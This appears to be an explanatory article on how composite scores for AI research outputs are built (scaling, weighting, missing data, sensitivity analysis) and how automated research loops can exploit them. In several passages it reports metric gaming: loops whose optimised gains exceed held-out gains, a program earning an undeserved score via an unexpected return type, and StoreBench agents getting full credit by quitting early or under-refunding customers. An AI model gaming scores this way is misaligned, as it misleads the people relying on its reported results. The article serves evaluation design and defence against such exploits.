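# Composite scores for AI research outputs, and what happens when automated research optimises them

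## What a composite score is and how automated research uses one

A composite score is a single number calculated from several measures. Statisticians usually call it a composite indicator and have long used such scores to compare countries. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, for example, combines eight figures, including patents per head, internet use and average years of schooling, into one score for a country's technological capacity. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a review that lists more than 160 composite indicators.

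Automated research also needs composite scores. An automated research system uses AI models to write programs or design experiments, often hundreds in a row, and it needs a way to tell better results from worse ones. Research results are seldom judged by a single goal. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) list accuracy, explanatory power, robustness, cost, novelty and societal impact among the goals a project may have at once, and add that these goals may have no stable order of importance. A composite score still puts them in an order, so which results count as better depends a good deal on how its builder combined the goals.

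### The parts of a composite

Raw measures come in different units, such as percentages, seconds and dollars. The builder therefore first puts them on a common scale, for instance from 0 to 1 with 1 as the best value. A measure on that common scale is a sub-score. Each sub-score then gets a weight, a number that states how much it should count. The aggregation rule is the formula or procedure that turns the sub-scores into one score or one ranking. The simplest rule is a weighted sum. With sub-scores s₁ to sₙ, and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the composite is

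S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

If the weights are equal, this is the plain average. Other rules multiply the sub-scores or compare ranks, and with these a weak sub-score can lower the composite score much more.

*ADAPT for Science* (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves designs for gravitational-wave detectors. Part of the system writes optimisation programs, which adjust a detector's mirrors, lasers and lengths to make it more sensitive. The system ranks these programs by a weighted sum of four sub-scores: the quality of the final design (weighted 0.7), performance throughout the run (0.1), physical validity (0.1) and improvement over the starting design (0.1). A rise of 0.1 in quality therefore adds 0.07 to the composite score, as much as a rise of 0.7 in any one of the other three.

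Sub-scores like these are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for the research quality somebody wants. Accuracy on a test set is a proxy for accuracy in use, and a simulated detector's sensitivity is a proxy for a real detector's sensitivity. A composite of proxies is also a proxy, and it adds a judgement about how much weight to give each part.

### The research loop

Most of these systems repeat a loop. A model proposes some code or an experiment. An evaluator, a separate program that the model is not allowed to change, runs the proposal and returns a score. A fixed rule then keeps or discards the proposal based on its score, and the next proposal builds on what has been kept. Andrej Karpathy's open-source project autoresearch popularised a very simple version of this loop in 2026, with a fixed benchmark, a single file for the model to edit, and a time limit on each experiment.

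Tsypin, Deshchenya and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Optimizer*, followed that pattern in chemistry. They started from Sella, an open-source program that moves the atoms of a molecule step by step until the molecule settles into a low-energy shape. Every step needs a calculation of the forces on the atoms, which is the expensive part in accurate work. The score to be lowered was therefore the number of force calculations relative to Sella's own number, averaged over many molecules, so that Sella itself scores 1. One turn of the loop ran as follows:

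1. An AI agent read the record of earlier attempts, failures included, and made one edit to the code.
2. The evaluator ran the edited program on 469 training structures, which took 60 to 90 seconds on average, and returned the cost and the amount of energy that the program had removed from the molecules.
3. The loop discarded the edit if any run ended in an error, if the program removed less energy on average than Sella does, or if the cost had not fallen by more than 0.0001.
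4. An edit that survived went through the same checks on 465 further structures.
5. If it passed again, it became the new champion, and the next edit started from there. Otherwise the agent went back to the old champion.

In 66 hours, an agent running Claude Fable 5.1 submitted 108 candidates, and the loop accepted 37. An agent running GPT-6 Astra submitted 672, and the loop accepted 29. On the training structures, their final programs needed about 65% and 75% as many force calculations as Sella, respectively.

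The energy check in the third step matters because a program can save force calculations by stopping too early. The check rejected 8 of the first agent's candidates and 115 of the second's, and a loop that scored only the number of force calculations could have counted some of these as improvements. Tsypin and colleagues made energy a requirement instead of combining it with the number of calculations in a composite score, so a candidate could not make up for a partly settled molecule by using fewer calculations.

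Other systems keep more than one leading candidate. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a piece of code. The system stores scored programs in a database, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which of them go into later prompts (Google DeepMind, 2025). The score therefore determines which programs later ones are built from.

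Users of AlphaEvolve supply the evaluator, which can combine several measures into a composite score. For users with several goals, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends starting with a weighted sum. The user rescales each measure to a comparable range, reverses the sign of those that should be small, and adds the weighted results. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* advises using secondary or proxy measures even when the user has a single core aim, on the grounds that more detailed scores improve the search. It also asks for a score that rises consistently as the candidates get better, which is demanding because the user must already be able to write down what "better" means.

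In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a formula whose value keeps falling, sometimes after a delay, as a geometric procedure removes the sharp points from a shape. Such a formula would show that the procedure always ends. The evaluator counted violations of this condition on a fixed list of 71 test shapes, and the search found a formula with none. The score was correct for those shapes, but the goal concerned shapes in general. Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on the formula, extended the list to 100 harder cases and searched again. Bérczi reports that most of the work went into revising the tests, features and scoring until they matched the mathematical aim.

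### Reporting a result and steering a search

Researchers may report a composite score to tell readers how good a finished result is, or an automated research loop may use it to choose which candidates to keep and what the model works on next. The same formula can serve both purposes, but an error in it does far more damage when the score guides the search.

Zhang and colleagues found an error in one of their own scoring functions. Their agents wrote solvers for a type of logic puzzle, and the function predicted how much computation a solver would need on large puzzles by fitting curves to its results on smaller ones. A solver that had run only on puzzles of up to 320 variables ranked second, ahead of a sixth-placed solver that had already handled 1,810. If the scores were only published in a table, the error would not make the solvers worse, and a reader who saw the largest tested size in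 the next column could correct for it. But a search steered by the function would make the barely tested solver one of its preferred parents for the next generation.

Repetition then makes the error grow. Suppose that every edit changes a program's true quality by +1 or −1 and also changes the error in its score by +1 or −1, perhaps because the edit happens to suit the test set. All four combinations are equally likely. If someone scores a batch of edits only to report on them, the errors cancel out on average. But a loop that keeps only the edits that raise the score keeps only those that add 1 to both quality and error. After 50 kept edits, the score has risen by 100 and the quality by 50.

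If the error is +2 or −2 instead, the loop also keeps edits that lower quality by 1 and raise the error by 2, because the score still goes up. Over 50 kept edits, the score again rises by 100 on average, but the average change in quality is zero. This happens without any model trying to cheat, because the loop keeps only the edits whose errors raise the score.

Measurements on real loops are consistent with this. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, ran loops of Karpathy's type on four language-model tasks. They compared the gain on the metric that the loop optimised with the gain on held-out measures, which use tests or data that the research system cannot see or optimise. By the 300th iteration, the gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the held-out gains, so anyone who looked only at the optimised metric would have overestimated the progress. In the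 task of pretraining a small language model, the loop reduced prediction error by 0.142 nats per token (a standard unit for such error) on its own validation text and by 0.058 on other text. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because the held-out tests used different texts and tasks, and even a sound improvement rarely carries over in full.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes the target of optimisation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes a crude example in which a program gets an undeserved high score by returning an unexpected type of value. A composite score can also fail in a less obvious way. Even if every sub-score is exact, the weights may rate a gain in one above a loss in another when no researcher would accept that trade. A search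 guided by the score will then favour candidates that improve the first at the expense of the second.

One part of the detector system of Feng and colleagues chooses which old design to start from, and 10% of its composite score rewards improvement over that starting point. During a search, a program can raise this sub-score by choosing a worse start. The instructions to the AI model include a warning against mistaking a large gain from a poor start for a good choice.

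Feng and colleagues also use their composites only to guide the search, not to report results. The published results use the detector's own loss, a direct measure of how far a design falls short, on eight detector layouts that were not used to develop the system. The mean loss was 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best standard optimiser. A badly chosen weight in a composite could have led the search to a worse program, but it could not have made that program's reported results look better than they were.

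### One number or several

The OECD describes a long dispute over whether to combine measures into a single score. "Aggregators" think that such a score can capture something real and that publishing it draws attention to what it captures. "Non-aggregators" would publish a good set of indicators without combining them, mainly because they regard the weights as arbitrary. The OECD does not try to settle the dispute. It grants that a composite is easier to interpret than many separate indicators, but warns that one "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its construction is not transparent.

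The argument for using a single number in automated research is mostly practical. If one candidate is more accurate and another more robust, the separate measures do not settle which should rank first, and it is impractical for a committee to decide each time in a loop with 672 candidates. A single number can rank any two candidates. The argument against it is that it hides where the winner is worse. Two candidates with the same composite can have quite different faults, and someone who sees only a rising curve of best scores cannot tell whether the research has improved or has traded one strength for another.

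An invented example, which later sections also use, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose an AI system has produced three methods for training neural networks, and each method has sub-scores from 0 to 1 for accuracy, robustness on new data and reproducibility.

| Method | Accuracy | Robustness on new data | Reproducibility | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.600 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.583 |
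| R | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.567 |

P has the highest average, 0.017 ahead of Q. It scores 0.35 higher than Q on accuracy and 0.10 higher on reproducibility, but 0.40 lower on robustness. A team that will only apply the method to data like its test data might gladly accept that trade-off. A team that expects its data to change might reject P however accurate it is, and might prefer R, which has the lowest average. The equal weights favour the first team, though nobody has yet given a reason for them. If the average guides a search, the weights affect more than the ranking, because the next candidates will be variations on P and will start from a robustness of 0.20.

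## Scales and fixed weights

Equal weights put method P first in the example above, but they applied to sub-scores that were already scaled. Scaling partly determines the ranking, because there are several ways to bring measures to a comparable range, and they can give different composites even with the same weights.

### Ways to scale a measure

Let X be a raw measurement, such as 82% accuracy, and s the sub-score made from it. Min-max scaling places X between the lowest and highest values in a set of results:

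s = (X − X_min) / (X_max − X_min)

The worst result gets 0 and the best gets 1. For a measure that should be low, such as cost, the builder subtracts s from 1. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe this as the most common choice for composite indicators. The main alternative is the z-score, which counts how many standard deviations X lies above or below the average of the set:

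s = (X − mean) / standard deviation

Z-scores all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whereas min-max sub-scores share only their end points. Paruolo and colleagues point out that no linear formula can equalise both the spread and the end points, and they expect z-scores to work less well when a few extreme results stretch the distribution.

Both formulas depend on the set of results. The table shows the equally weighted average of the sub-scores for methods P, Q and R, before and after rescaling each sub-score over the three methods.

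| Scaling | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sub-scores | 0.600 | 0.583 | 0.567 |
| Min-max over the three methods | 0.667 | 0.455 | 0.333 |
| z-scores over the three methods | 0.44 | −0.07 | −0.37 |

With min-max scaling, P's lead over Q grows from 0.017 to 0.212. Min-max scaling stretches the range of each measure over the whole scale, and reproducibility has a range of only 0.15 (from 0.50 to 0.65), while robustness has a range of 0.60. A gain of 0.01 in reproducibility therefore counts four times as much as the same gain in robustness. If a search then adds a broken fourth method, with accuracy 0.40, robustness 0.20 and reproducibility 0.05, P's lead over Q shrinks to 0.045, though neither method has changed. A loop that recalculates the range from its current candidates thus keeps changing its own target, so its builder should freeze the range before the search starts.

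The other two scales use named results instead of a whole set. One is the ratio to a baseline:

s = X / X_baseline

The chemistry loop of Tsypin and colleagues used this scale, with Sella at 1. The scale works only if the baseline is well above zero. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can improve an AI agent by retraining its model and rewriting the program around it. The original agent completed 0.56% of the customer-service tasks and none of the tasks that involve operating apps. After GPT-6 Astra worked on it, the agent completed 73.89% and 37.91% respectively. The first score is 132 times its baseline, but the second cannot be expressed as a ratio because its baseline is zero.

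Two anchors avoid this problem. An anchor is a reference result that fixes a point on the scale, such as a baseline (low) and a published method (high):

s = (X − X_low) / (X_high − X_low)

A sub-score of 0 now means no better than the baseline, and 1 means as good as the published method. The formula is the same as for min-max, but the end points have a meaning and don't change when new results arrive. Sub-scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

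Some builders cap their scales at both ends, which can remove information that an optimiser needs. In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) had AI agents run a simulated online clothes shop. Their sub-score for business results was limited to a range from 0, the level of a scripted shopkeeper who attends but never acts, to 1, the level of the best scripted strategy. When they trained a weaker model on the composite, it almost never made a profit, so all its attempts scored 0 for business and it learned nothing in the first four training steps. They then let the sub-score fall to −2 during training and kept the official scale for reporting.

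Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, had a similar problem with the MinervaScore, a composite that grades the statistical evidence for trading strategies. One of its measures, which runs from 0 to 1, was exactly 0 for 60–95% of the records, depending on the type of strategy. They replaced it with the unbounded statistic it is derived from, so that a record that narrowly misses no longer gets the same value as one that falls far short.

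All these scales also assume that higher values of a measure are always better or always worse. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put AI agents through ten psychology experiments and scaled their accuracy against human participants, with 0.5 for the average person. They left preferences off this scale because it would have rewarded an agent for holding a preference more strongly than people do.

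### The scale is itself a weight

In a weighted sum of anchored sub-scores, one more raw unit of measure i raises the composite by

wᵢ / (X_high,i − X_low,i)

The distance between the anchors therefore works as a second weight. If accuracy has weight w, each percentage point adds w/100 to the composite when the anchors are 0% and 100%, but w/20, five times as much, when they are 70% and 90%.

Xiao and colleagues make this second weight explicit. They average the raw percentages on five sets of tasks, with fixed weights proportional to 1/(reference score − baseline score). The baseline is the original agent, and the reference is an agent built on the developer's own instruction-tuned version of the same model. The weights below follow from the baseline and reference scores for the larger of two starting models.

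| Task set | Baseline (%) | Reference (%) | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.40 | 29.25 | 28.85 | 0.25 |
| TB-Lite (terminal commands) | 2.50 | 46.48 | 43.98 | 0.17 |
| AppWorld (operating apps) | 0.00 | 33.33 | 33.33 | 0.22 |
| τ²-bench Telecom (customer service) | 0.56 | 98.89 | 98.33 | 0.07 |
| BFCL-V4 (tool use and memory) | 1.83 | 26.79 | 24.96 | 0.29 |

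The composite multiplies each gain by 1/gap, which gives the fraction of the gap that the agent has closed, and weights these fractions equally. A percentage point on BFCL-V4 therefore counts almost four times as much as one on Telecom. GPT-6 Astra closed 80%, 50%, 114%, 75% and 96% of the five gaps, an average of 83%. Telecom supplied 40% of Astra's lead over the second-placed Claude Opus 5, compared with the 69% it would have supplied under a plain average of the raw percentages.

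This method makes the weights depend on how good the reference is. For the smaller starting model, the reference agent completed only 15.69% of the AppWorld tasks, and AppWorld's weight rose from 0.22 to 0.36, although a weak reference doesn't make the tasks more important. If a reference beat its baseline by only 2 points, its task set would count more than twelve times as much as one with a gap of 25, and a small measurement error in the gap would change the weight substantially. Because the anchors have no cap, the surplus from the 114% on AppWorld also made up for part of the shortfall on TB-Lite.

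Instead of a gap, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, divide by a spread. Their Scientist World turns 1,000 research papers into tasks in which an AI agent tries to improve on the paper's method. The score for each paper is the Frontier-Normalized Improvement:

FNI = 100 Σ w δ / (σ b)

The sum runs over the metrics in the paper's experiments. For each metric, δ is the agent's gain over the paper's method, negative if the agent did worse, and w is the weight. The divisor σ is the spread of a fixed reference group of leading systems on that metric, and b is a constant that makes the group's average absolute FNI equal to 100. An agent that matches the paper gets 0.

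Suppose two metrics have equal weights, and the group's spread is 0.5 points on the first and 5 points on the second. A gain of 1 point on the first then adds as much to the composite score as a gain of 10 on the second. This is reasonable if the leading systems scored alike on the first metric because progress on it is hard. But they may have scored alike because the metric hardly responds to anything a researcher does, in which case the formula magnifies noise. Someone would have to examine each metric to tell which explanation applies, and a task in Scientist World has 32 metrics on average, half of them hidden from the agent.

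### Missing components

Sometimes a sub-score is missing because a test does not apply or a run broke off. A common remedy is to renormalise the weights, dropping the missing term and dividing the other weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. This is equivalent to filling the gap with the weighted average of the sub-scores that are present, so it amounts to assuming that the system would have done as well on the missing part as on the rest. That assumption would be badly wrong for method P, whose equally weighted average would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 if the robustness test were missing.

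Fernandez and colleagues renormalise in a case where it does little harm. Their composite gives a weight of 0.15 to completing an experiment, 0.35 to accuracy and 0.50 to showing the patterns that people typically show. Two of the ten experiments have no accuracy score, so their remaining weights rise to 0.23 and 0.77. A script that presses random keys always completes the experiment, and it averages 37.8 points out of 100 on these two, compared with 29.7 on the other eight. Agents can still be compared because the accuracy score is missing for all of them, but a score of 40 means less on these two experiments than on most of the others.

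The danger is greater when a system can influence what is missing. Fernandez and colleagues count a task as 0 if it returns no scores, since leaving it out would reward a model for abandoning the tasks it does badly. Their results suggest how much such a rule can matter. One model, qwen3-vl-235b-instruct, averaged 26.4 over all its sessions and came last of four. Only 41 of its 100 sessions produced enough data to test the human patterns properly, and over sessions of that kind it averaged 48.3 and came third.

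An early version of StoreBench had this kind of loophole. Its continuity sub-score divided the periods an agent attended by the periods it had played, so an agent that quit after 5 of 60 periods got full marks. Raghuvanshi and colleagues now divide by the total number of periods in the task.

The people who build the evaluator should therefore fix the list of components and the rule for gaps before the search begins. They can renormalise if a gap affects every system alike. If a system can cause the gap, it should get a 0 for that component or no composite, and a search loop should discard any candidate without a composite. The MinervaScore partly follows both rules. It renormalises when a whole test is unavailable, but gives no score if one essential statistic is missing. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark of whether robots keep to their operating rules, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) recommend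 reporting unsupported tests separately from failed ones, and stating next to each score how much of the benchmark it covers.

### Choosing fixed weights

The ratio of two weights in a weighted sum is a trade-off rate. If accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and robustness 0.2, a loss of 0.01 in accuracy cancels a gain of 0.03 in robustness. A method for choosing weights is only as good as the trade-off rates it produces. The methods below give every system the same weights, unlike methods that fit weights to each system.

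Equal weights are the easiest to explain, and they avoid an argument about importance. They still express a judgement that a full step on one scale is worth a full step on any other. They also make a topic's weight depend on how many components measure it. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe’s Sustainable Development Goal performance* gives equal weight to 166 indicators, of which 57 concern the environment, so the environment makes up 34% of the index. If the builder of the example above measured accuracy on two test sets, and each method did equally well on both, accuracy would make up half of the composite, and P would lead Q by 0.100 instead of 0.017. For this reason, *Developing the multi-dimensional mobility divide index (MDI) as a methodology*, which concerns access to public transport, rules out equal weights from the start.

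Experts can instead each divide, say, 100 points among the components, giving more to those that matter more, and the builder averages the results. This draws on the judgement of people who know the field, but the question they answer is vague. An expert may give robustness 40 points because it is important in general, without knowing whether its scale runs from useless to perfect or covers only a narrow range. The formula then uses the 40 points as a trade-off rate that the expert never considered. It would be safer to show experts the scales and ask how much accuracy they would give up for a stated gain in robustness. Experts may also disagree, and an average can hide two camps with opposite views. *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* notes that importance varies from person to person, which makes any single set of weights controversial.

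Pairwise comparison breaks the judgement into smaller questions. In the best-known version, the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare each pair of components and say how many times as important one is as the other. The builder enters the answers in a matrix and calculates the weights that fit them best (the matrix's principal eigenvector). Suppose that experts rate robustness as twice as important as accuracy, accuracy as twice as important as reproducibility, and robustness as twice as important as reproducibility. The first two answers imply that the last should be four times, so no set of weights fits all three exactly. The best fit is about 0.49 for robustness, 0.31 for accuracy and 0.20 for reproducibility. Large conflicts suggest that the experts have no stable view.

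The number of comparisons grows quickly, because n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The OECD handbook applies the method to the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index, which form 28 pairs. The 32 metrics of an average Scientist World task would form 496. The method also shares a weakness with a budget of points, because "twice as important" does not refer to any particular step on the scales.

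Principal component analysis derives the weights from the data, without expert judgement. It finds the weighted combination of sub-scores that varies most between results. It assumes that measures which rise and fall together reflect what the composite should capture. Suppose that two of three standardised sub-scores have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with the third. The first principal component then gives equal weights to the correlated pair and zero to the third, even if the third is the reason for doing the research. Paruolo and colleagues object that such weights ignore the values behind an index and are hard to interpret and explain. They mention that the Product Market Regulation Index switched from this method to a simpler one. The mobility study adds that such statistical methods need a lot of good data.

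*The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* proposes a compromise in which experts set a minimum and a maximum for each weight, and an algorithm then picks the weights within those limits that separate the results most clearly. The limits exclude weights that contradict the purpose of the composite, and the algorithm leaves less room for errors of judgement. Clear separation is useful statistically, but it has little to do with which research results are more valuable.

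Regression on human judgements derives weights from overall ratings. *Disentangling the value equation*, a study of how to measure the value of health care, takes patients' health-related quality of life as the overall measure, estimates how strongly each separate outcome predicts it, and uses the standardised coefficients as weights. A research group could do the same with experts' overall grades for a few hundred finished results. Experts often find it easier to give such grades than to name weights.

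The method assumes that the overall grades are sound and that a weighted sum can reproduce them. If polished reports impress graders, the regression will give weight to anything that correlates with polish. If accuracy and robustness rise and fall together in the sample, the data contain little information about which one the graders valued, so the two weights will be unreliable even when the weighted sum predicts the grades well. Such weights may be good enough for predicting grades on similar results, but a search can produce results with high accuracy and low robustness, where the split between the two weights matters most.

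### Nominal and effective weights

Even carefully chosen weights can have unintended effects. A sub-score's nominal weight is the number in the formula, while its effective weight is how much it contributes to differences in the composite. The effective weight depends on the nominal weight, but also on how much the sub-scores vary and how they correlate.

A sub-score does not affect the ranking if it is the same for every system. All seven models that Raghuvanshi and colleagues compared on the main StoreBench tasks scored 1.000 for continuity, so its nominal weight of 0.10 did not affect their order. The business sub-score has a nominal weight of 0.70 but accounts for 87% of the difference between the first and last models. In Qin and colleagues' comparison of four robot systems, one component with a quarter of the weight ranges only from 0.997 to 1.000. Such components may still be worth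 keeping, because they would lower the score of a future system that quits early or breaks a rule.

Paruolo and colleagues propose to measure the influence of a sub-score xᵢ on a composite y by the correlation ratio:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

To calculate the correlation ratio of xᵢ, one groups the results by their value of xᵢ, averages the composite y within each group, and divides the variance of these averages by the total variance of y. The ratio runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if xᵢ were the same for all results. If the relation between xᵢ and y is linear, the ratio equals their squared correlation.

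The paper's example is a university dean who gives equal weights to publications, teaching and administration. In the first case, the three are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1 each. The composite has a variance of (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1. Publications supply 7/9 of this, or 78%, and the other two 1/9 each, or 11%, so publications have seven times the influence of either other component despite the equal weights. (The paper prints 1/63, about 1.6%, for each of the other two, but its definition gives 1/9, and for uncorrelated measures the shares must add up to 1.)

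Standardising the three measures removes this difference but not the effect of correlation. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the correlation ratio is 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two. By this measure, publications count for about a third as much as teaching, because teaching and administration partly measure the same thing and the composite counts what they share twice.

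An older measure of effective weight divides the covariance between the composite and the weighted sub-score by the variance of the composite. The values always sum to 1, but some can be negative. For P, Q and R with equal weights, they are 5.5 for accuracy, 1.5 for reproducibility and −6.0 for robustness. The negative value means that the composite ranks these three methods in reverse order of robustness, even though robustness has a third of the nominal weight. Paruolo and colleagues prefer the correlation ratio partly because it cannot be negative. In this example, however, a builder most needs to know the sign. The squared correlation between robustness and the composite is 0.96, so without the sign, robustness would look like a component that the composite rewards.

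Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that the components' nominal weights hardly ever matched their measured influence. In most of the indices, correlations between components meant that no set of non-negative weights adding up to 1 could have produced the importance the developers intended. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) later presented three tools that help developers and users study the effects of weights.

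In a recent example, Santoni and colleagues audited the MinervaScore on 359,062 simulated trading records. They calculated how much each of the score's five components contributes for a theoretically perfect strategy, and how much it contributes on average across those records.

| Component | Nominal weight | Share for a perfect strategy | Share over the real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, allowing for the number of strategies tried | 0.35 | 32.7% | 76.9% |
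| Consistency between old and new data | 0.25 | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| Advantage over a benchmark | 0.20 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Length of the track record | 0.10 | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Stability across market conditions | 0.10 | 39.2% | 7.6% |

These are shares of the score, not of its variance, so they differ somewhat from correlation ratios. Stability and track record have the same nominal weight, but stability's theoretical maximum contribution is more than eleven times as large because of how the sub-scores are scaled. With the published constants, the stability sub-score can reach about 11.6, while the track record sub-score cannot exceed 1. The contribution of consistency is just as sensitive to its scale. Its divisor is 10.0 when calculated from all records, but would have been about 1.1 without the extreme values, which would have made the component count nine times as much.

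The difference between the last two columns matters for automated research. Stability contributes little among existing strategies, so an audit of those alone would reveal no problem. But a search that pushed every component towards its limit would gain most from stability, which Santoni and colleagues describe as the most improvised part of their score. They calculate the MinervaScore only after a search has finished and warn against using it to guide one.

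### Sensitivity analysis

No method yields weights that everybody must accept, so a builder should find out how much the scores and ranks depend on them. In a sensitivity analysis, the builder lists the choices that could reasonably have been different, such as the weights, the scales and the treatment of missing data. The builder then recalculates all scores and ranks under many combinations of these choices and works out which choices caused the variation.

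In the example with P, Q and R, a small change in the weights reverses the ranking. With weights of 0.3 for accuracy, 0.4 for robustness and 0.3 for reproducibility, P scores 0.560, Q 0.585 and R 0.590. If accuracy and reproducibility keep equal weights, P comes first when the weight for robustness is below 0.360, Q when it is between 0.360 and 0.385, and R when it is above 0.385. If the weights are drawn at random from all sets that add up to 1, P comes first in 57% of the draws, R in 40% and Q in 3%.

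To see where the variation comes from, suppose the team is also unsure how to scale accuracy. A trivial method already reaches 0.20, so the team considers making 0.20 the zero point. The table gives P's lead over R under the four combinations.

| Weights (accuracy, robustness, reproducibility) | Accuracy scaled from 0 | Accuracy scaled from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.033 | 0.079 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | −0.030 | 0.011 |

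The formula for the correlation ratio also applies here, with the lead as y and each choice in turn as xᵢ. The average lead is 0.056 with equal weights and −0.009 with the other weights, and this difference accounts for 69% of the variance in the table. The choice of scale accounts for nearly all of the remaining 31%. The team should therefore work on the weights first, though the zero point alone can determine whether P or R wins when robustness has a weight of 0.4.

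Raghuvanshi and colleagues tested three sets of weights on StoreBench: the official 0.7 for business, 0.2 for reliability and 0.1 for continuity; a version with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1; and business alone. The top four models and the last kept their places, but GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash when reliability counted more. The comparison with human experts is less stable, because it depends on how much punctual deliveries and refunds are worth. The experts lead the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by 0.708 to 0.700 with the official weights, but trail it by 0.599 to 0.614 on business alone. With the heavier weight on reliability, their lead would grow to about 0.03.

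In CogArena, the order of the four models stayed the same under three alternative sets of weights, one of which gave no weight to completion or accuracy. The rule for incomplete sessions mattered more, because which model came third depended on it. MinervaScore rankings also changed little when Santoni and colleagues raised or lowered each weight by 20%, with a correlation of at least 0.997 between the new and old rankings in every case.

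This kind of stability is reassuring for a published ranking, but it does not show that a score is safe to optimise. The MinervaScore passed its stability test even though one component with a weight of 0.10 dominates at the top of the scale. The test covered existing strategies, few of which come near the top.

Finished systems also tend to be good or bad at many things at once. For example, three systems might have sub-scores of (0.7, 0.7), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.3). Every set of positive weights puts them in the same order, so a sensitivity analysis would show no change in the ranking. Suppose a search then starts from the best system, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and finds an edit that adds 0.1 to the first sub-score and takes 0.2 from the second. The composite rises by 0.01, so the search keeps the edit. After three such edits the sub-scores are (1.0, 0.1), and the composite has risen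 from 0.70 to 0.73. With equal weights it would have fallen to 0.55, and the search would have rejected each edit, even though the choice of weights made no difference to the original ranking.

Varying the weights also cannot reveal that a sub-score is easy to cheat. Raghuvanshi and colleagues distinguish between "no current model exploits this" and "no optimizer can profit from this", and they tested the second claim separately. They searched the code and 756 early runs for loopholes. One loophole let an agent refund customers 80 cents on the dollar and still get full credit for handling the return. After closing the loopholes, they wrote a scripted strategy that tries all of them. It averages 0.04, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for the honest strategies that trade. On one task, they also ran 300 episodes of random search and 300 of hill climbing, which keeps only changes that raise the score.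 The best results were 0.21 and 0.40, against a pass mark of 0.72. These searches used little compute and covered only one task, so a stronger optimiser might still find a loophole.

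## How far a strength can make up for a weakness

In an earlier example, three edits raised a weighted sum with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 while taking a system's sub-scores from (0.7, 0.7) to (1.0, 0.1). Gains on one sub-score offset larger losses on the other. Compensability is the degree to which an aggregation rule allows this, and a builder can reduce it without changing the weights. A weighted geometric mean, s₁^0.7 × s₂^0.3, would fall from 0.700 to 0.695 after the first edit and to 0.501 after all three.

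### Weights as rates of exchange

The trade-off rate is the gain in sub-score j that offsets the loss of one unit of sub-score i, with the composite S unchanged. For small changes, the loss costs ∂S/∂sᵢ per unit and the gain earns ∂S/∂sⱼ per unit, so the rate is

Tᵢⱼ = (∂S/∂sᵢ) / (∂S/∂sⱼ)

In a weighted sum, the derivative with respect to each measure is that measure's weight, so Tᵢⱼ = wᵢ/wⱼ. This rate is the same for a system that scores 0.9 on both measures as for one that scores 0.9 and 0.1.

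Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, use this derivation to criticise a common practice. Builders tend to give larger weights to the components they consider more important and then use those weights in a sum. But weights in a sum act as rates of exchange, which depend on the units of measurement, whereas a component's importance does not. Suppose a sustainability index lets €100 million of national income make up for one percentage point of protected species. In a country of a million people, that is €100 per head. If the builder switches from total income to income per head, the ratio of the two weights must fall from 100 million to 100, though protecting species is as important as before. Rescaling both measures to a common range doesn't remove the problem, because the right weights then depend on the range.

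According to Munda and Nardo, only one way of setting weights for a sum avoids this confusion. The builder takes two options that differ on just two measures and adjusts one value until the experts are indifferent between them. Suppose a team would give up 0.10 of accuracy for 0.05 of robustness, and 0.05 of accuracy for 0.10 of reproducibility. Robustness then has twice the weight of accuracy, and reproducibility has half. Since the weights add up to 1, they are 0.29 for accuracy, 0.57 for robustness and 0.14 for reproducibility. For n measures, the team must answer n − 1 such questions, which is harder than handing out points for importance. The method also assumes that the scores are known with certainty, which is rarely true of research scores.

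Munda and Nardo conclude that builders who want their weights to express importance need a non-compensatory rule, such as one that compares options pair by pair and counts votes. They also point out how much a sum lets one component replace another. In an environmental index, cleaner air can make up for a loss of drinking water. Because the rate is constant, the same improvement in air offsets the same loss of water even when there is almost no water left.

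### Rules that make a weakness cost more

A weighted geometric mean multiplies the sub-scores, with the weights as exponents:

G = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

Its derivative with respect to sᵢ is wᵢG/sᵢ, so the trade-off rate is

Tᵢⱼ = (wᵢ/wⱼ) × (sⱼ/sᵢ)

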